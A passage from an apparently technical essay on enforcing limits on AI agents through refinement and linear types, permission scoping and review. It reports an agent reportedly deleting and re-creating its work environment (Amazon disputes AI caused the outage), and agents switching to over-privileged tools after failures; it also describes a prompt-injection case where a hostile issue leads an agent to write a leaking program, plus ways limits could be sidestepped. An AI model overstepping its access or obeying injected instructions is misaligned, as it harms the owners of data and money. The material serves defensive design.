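and contains the values x of type T for which the condition φ(x) holds. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the example of an integer between 0 and 255. A function that requires such a number won't accept an ordinary integer until the caller has proved that it lies within the bounds. In general, the compiler accepts a value that satisfies φ where the program requires ψ if

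(facts known at that point) ∧ φ(x) ⇒ ψ(x).

*Liquid types* limit the conditions to a logic in which a program called an SMT solver can check these implications automatically. In *AeonBox*, Fonseca contrasts this with the proof language Lean, where a person or an agent has to write the proofs. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes using Lean to check the actions of financial agents. AeonBox is an agent system in which the model writes programs in Aeon, Fonseca's language with liquid types. The agent has no terminal and can act only through a library whose types include conditions.

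Fonseca's library is for GitHub, but a payment library could use the same notation, slightly simplified here:

```
def isApproved (s: Supplier) : {b:Bool | b = approved s}

def pay (s: {s:Supplier | approved s})
        (a: {a:Int | 0 < a && a <= 5000}) : Receipt
```

The name `approved` appears only in types and has no code behind it. The trusted function `isApproved` looks up the supplier in the company's register. Now compare two programs:

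```
pay supplier 100                                        # rejected
if isApproved supplier then pay supplier 100 else stop  # accepted
```

In the first case, the compiler has no information about the supplier, so it can't prove `approved supplier`. In the second, the payment happens only when `isApproved` returns true, and that result equals `approved supplier`, so the compiler can prove the condition. The compiler checks only that every path to a payment passes through the lookup, without reading the register itself.

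These types would still accept the split bill, because 4,900 is below the limit each time. To catch it, the type has to track what the program has already spent. Fonseca does something similar to protect private code. An AeonBox program carries a *session*, a linear value that each operation uses up and replaces. Reading a private repository returns a session marked as tainted. This mark is a data label on the whole session, and the function for posting a public issue requires a session without it. In Fonseca's example, a hostile issue contains instructions to publish the contents of the largest private repository. The agent writes a program to do this, but the compiler rejects it before it runs, because no untainted session remains after the read.

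A wallet can carry a running total in the same way:

```
def pay (1 w: Wallet)
        (s: {s:Supplier | approved s})
        (a: {a:Int | 0 < a && spent w + a <= 5000})
        : {w2:Wallet | spent w2 = spent w + a}
```

The `1` makes the wallet linear, so the program can't reuse the original wallet after a payment. With a new wallet, `spent w` is 0 and the first payment of 4,900 passes. The returned wallet has `spent w2 = 4900`, so the compiler rejects a second payment of 4,900 because it would require 9,800 ≤ 5,000. If the amounts come from invoices, the program has to compare each one with the remaining allowance before it pays. But an agent that gets a new wallet every morning can still get around the limit by splitting a bill over three days.

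### Someone has to write the right condition

Suppose a developer wants to restrict reading to one folder and writes this:

```
def readFile (p: {p:String | startsWith p "/work/invoices"}) : String
```

The condition accepts `/work/invoices/../payroll/salaries.csv`, in which `..` leads back up to `/work`. It also accepts a neighboring folder named `/work/invoices-private`. The compiler would prove for every program that the path starts with `/work/invoices`, but the developer meant to limit access to that folder. A better library would check where the path leads, as ELBA's file library does.

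Duplicate payments are hard to prevent for a similar reason. A developer could require that an invoice's number not already appear in the log, but a second copy may arrive as "INV104" when the first was "INV-104". The large companies in Trustmi's data typically already had automatic checks for duplicates.

AeonBox protects GitHub data only "within the boundaries we modeled at least", as Fonseca puts it. If the library also had a function for commenting on public issues, and its author forgot to require an untainted session, the attack would succeed through a comment. The functions that contact GitHub are written in Python, and Aeon doesn't check the code against their stated types. Fonseca demonstrates one blocked attack and reports no benchmark results, so the argument for AeonBox depends on how its mechanism works.

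Writing the conditions by hand also takes work. *NOMOS* describes this as moving the bottleneck from the model to the person who writes the policy, and proposes compiling written policies into checks automatically. A person still has to decide what the policy means, such as whether a customer must confirm every change separately or can approve a batch with one "yes". The violation rate in *NOMOS* depends on that decision.

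Many developers leave conditions in the prompt instead of enforcing them in code. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 5,017 constraints on model calls in agent programs and found that the programs enforced 78%. But of the constraints that belonged to the prompt, 67% were only requests to the model, and ordinary code could have checked 268 of these.

### Why agents get more rights than they need

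Permissions tend to grow because a missing one stops a task at once and prompts a complaint, while an unneeded one causes no error, as Android developers found. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that additions that each seem reasonable can add up to far too much access.

Agents often inherit a person's rights. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services tool for tracking costs was down for about 13 hours in one region in mainland China. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working in. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper's sources said that AI tools had the same permissions as human workers and that their output did not go through the usual approval. Amazon denies that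 AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. In both accounts, the access was too broad. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

Companies usually assign rights by role because nobody could adjust an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this compromise is unnecessary for agents, because their tasks arrive as text and software can calculate the permissions from it. Some services already support short-lived credentials. For instance, a GitHub app can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories.

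An agent that can choose between tools may pick one with more privilege than its task needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labeling each tool with its privilege made agents less likely to pick a powerful tool too early. After a tool failed, however, the labels often only delayed the switch to a more powerful one. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. Withholding the powerful tool is safer still, because an agent under pressure to finish may ignore both the labels and the instruction.

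It is still unclear how many agents in use have permissions they don't need, and none of the works cited here counts them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found in a user study that people continue to grant agents too many permissions, though they become more cautious after an agent makes mistakes. Fonseca quotes Anthropic's figure that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how many approvals were careless.

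For payments, the combination of rights matters more than their number. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments can put separate financial controls under one identity. If the invoice agent can also edit the supplier register, it can add a stranger and pay them, and the payment will still satisfy the condition `approved s`.

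### An exercise for the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer sees only this line and trusts the compiler and the libraries:

```
payInvoices : List Order -> {ReadFile, WriteFile, Pay} Summary
```

| Question | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Can the program open its own network connection? | The type: no |
| Can it start another program? | The type: no |
| Could running it cost money? | The type: yes |
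| Whom does it pay, and how much? | The arguments of `pay` |
| Can it edit the supplier register? | The paths it writes to |
| Does it add to the log or replace it? | The calls that write to the log |
| Can it pay an invoice twice? | The loop and the record of past payments |
| Did the user want payments or only a list? | Judgment about the purpose |
| Did Acme deliver the goods? | Judgment, or someone who knows |
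| Should the company dispute the price? | Judgment about the purpose |

Refinement types can express the four middle questions as conditions in the signature. The reviewer then reads a few conditions instead of every program, but has to check that the conditions are right and that the agent can't change the data they depend on.

The delivery check could also move from the reviewer to the code. If the warehouse records every delivery, a developer can require `delivered invoice` before a payment, and the compiler will reject programs that skip the check. The company then depends on whoever enters the deliveries to record them correctly. There may be no such record for a consultant's bill, in which case the reviewer has to ask the person who hired the consultant.
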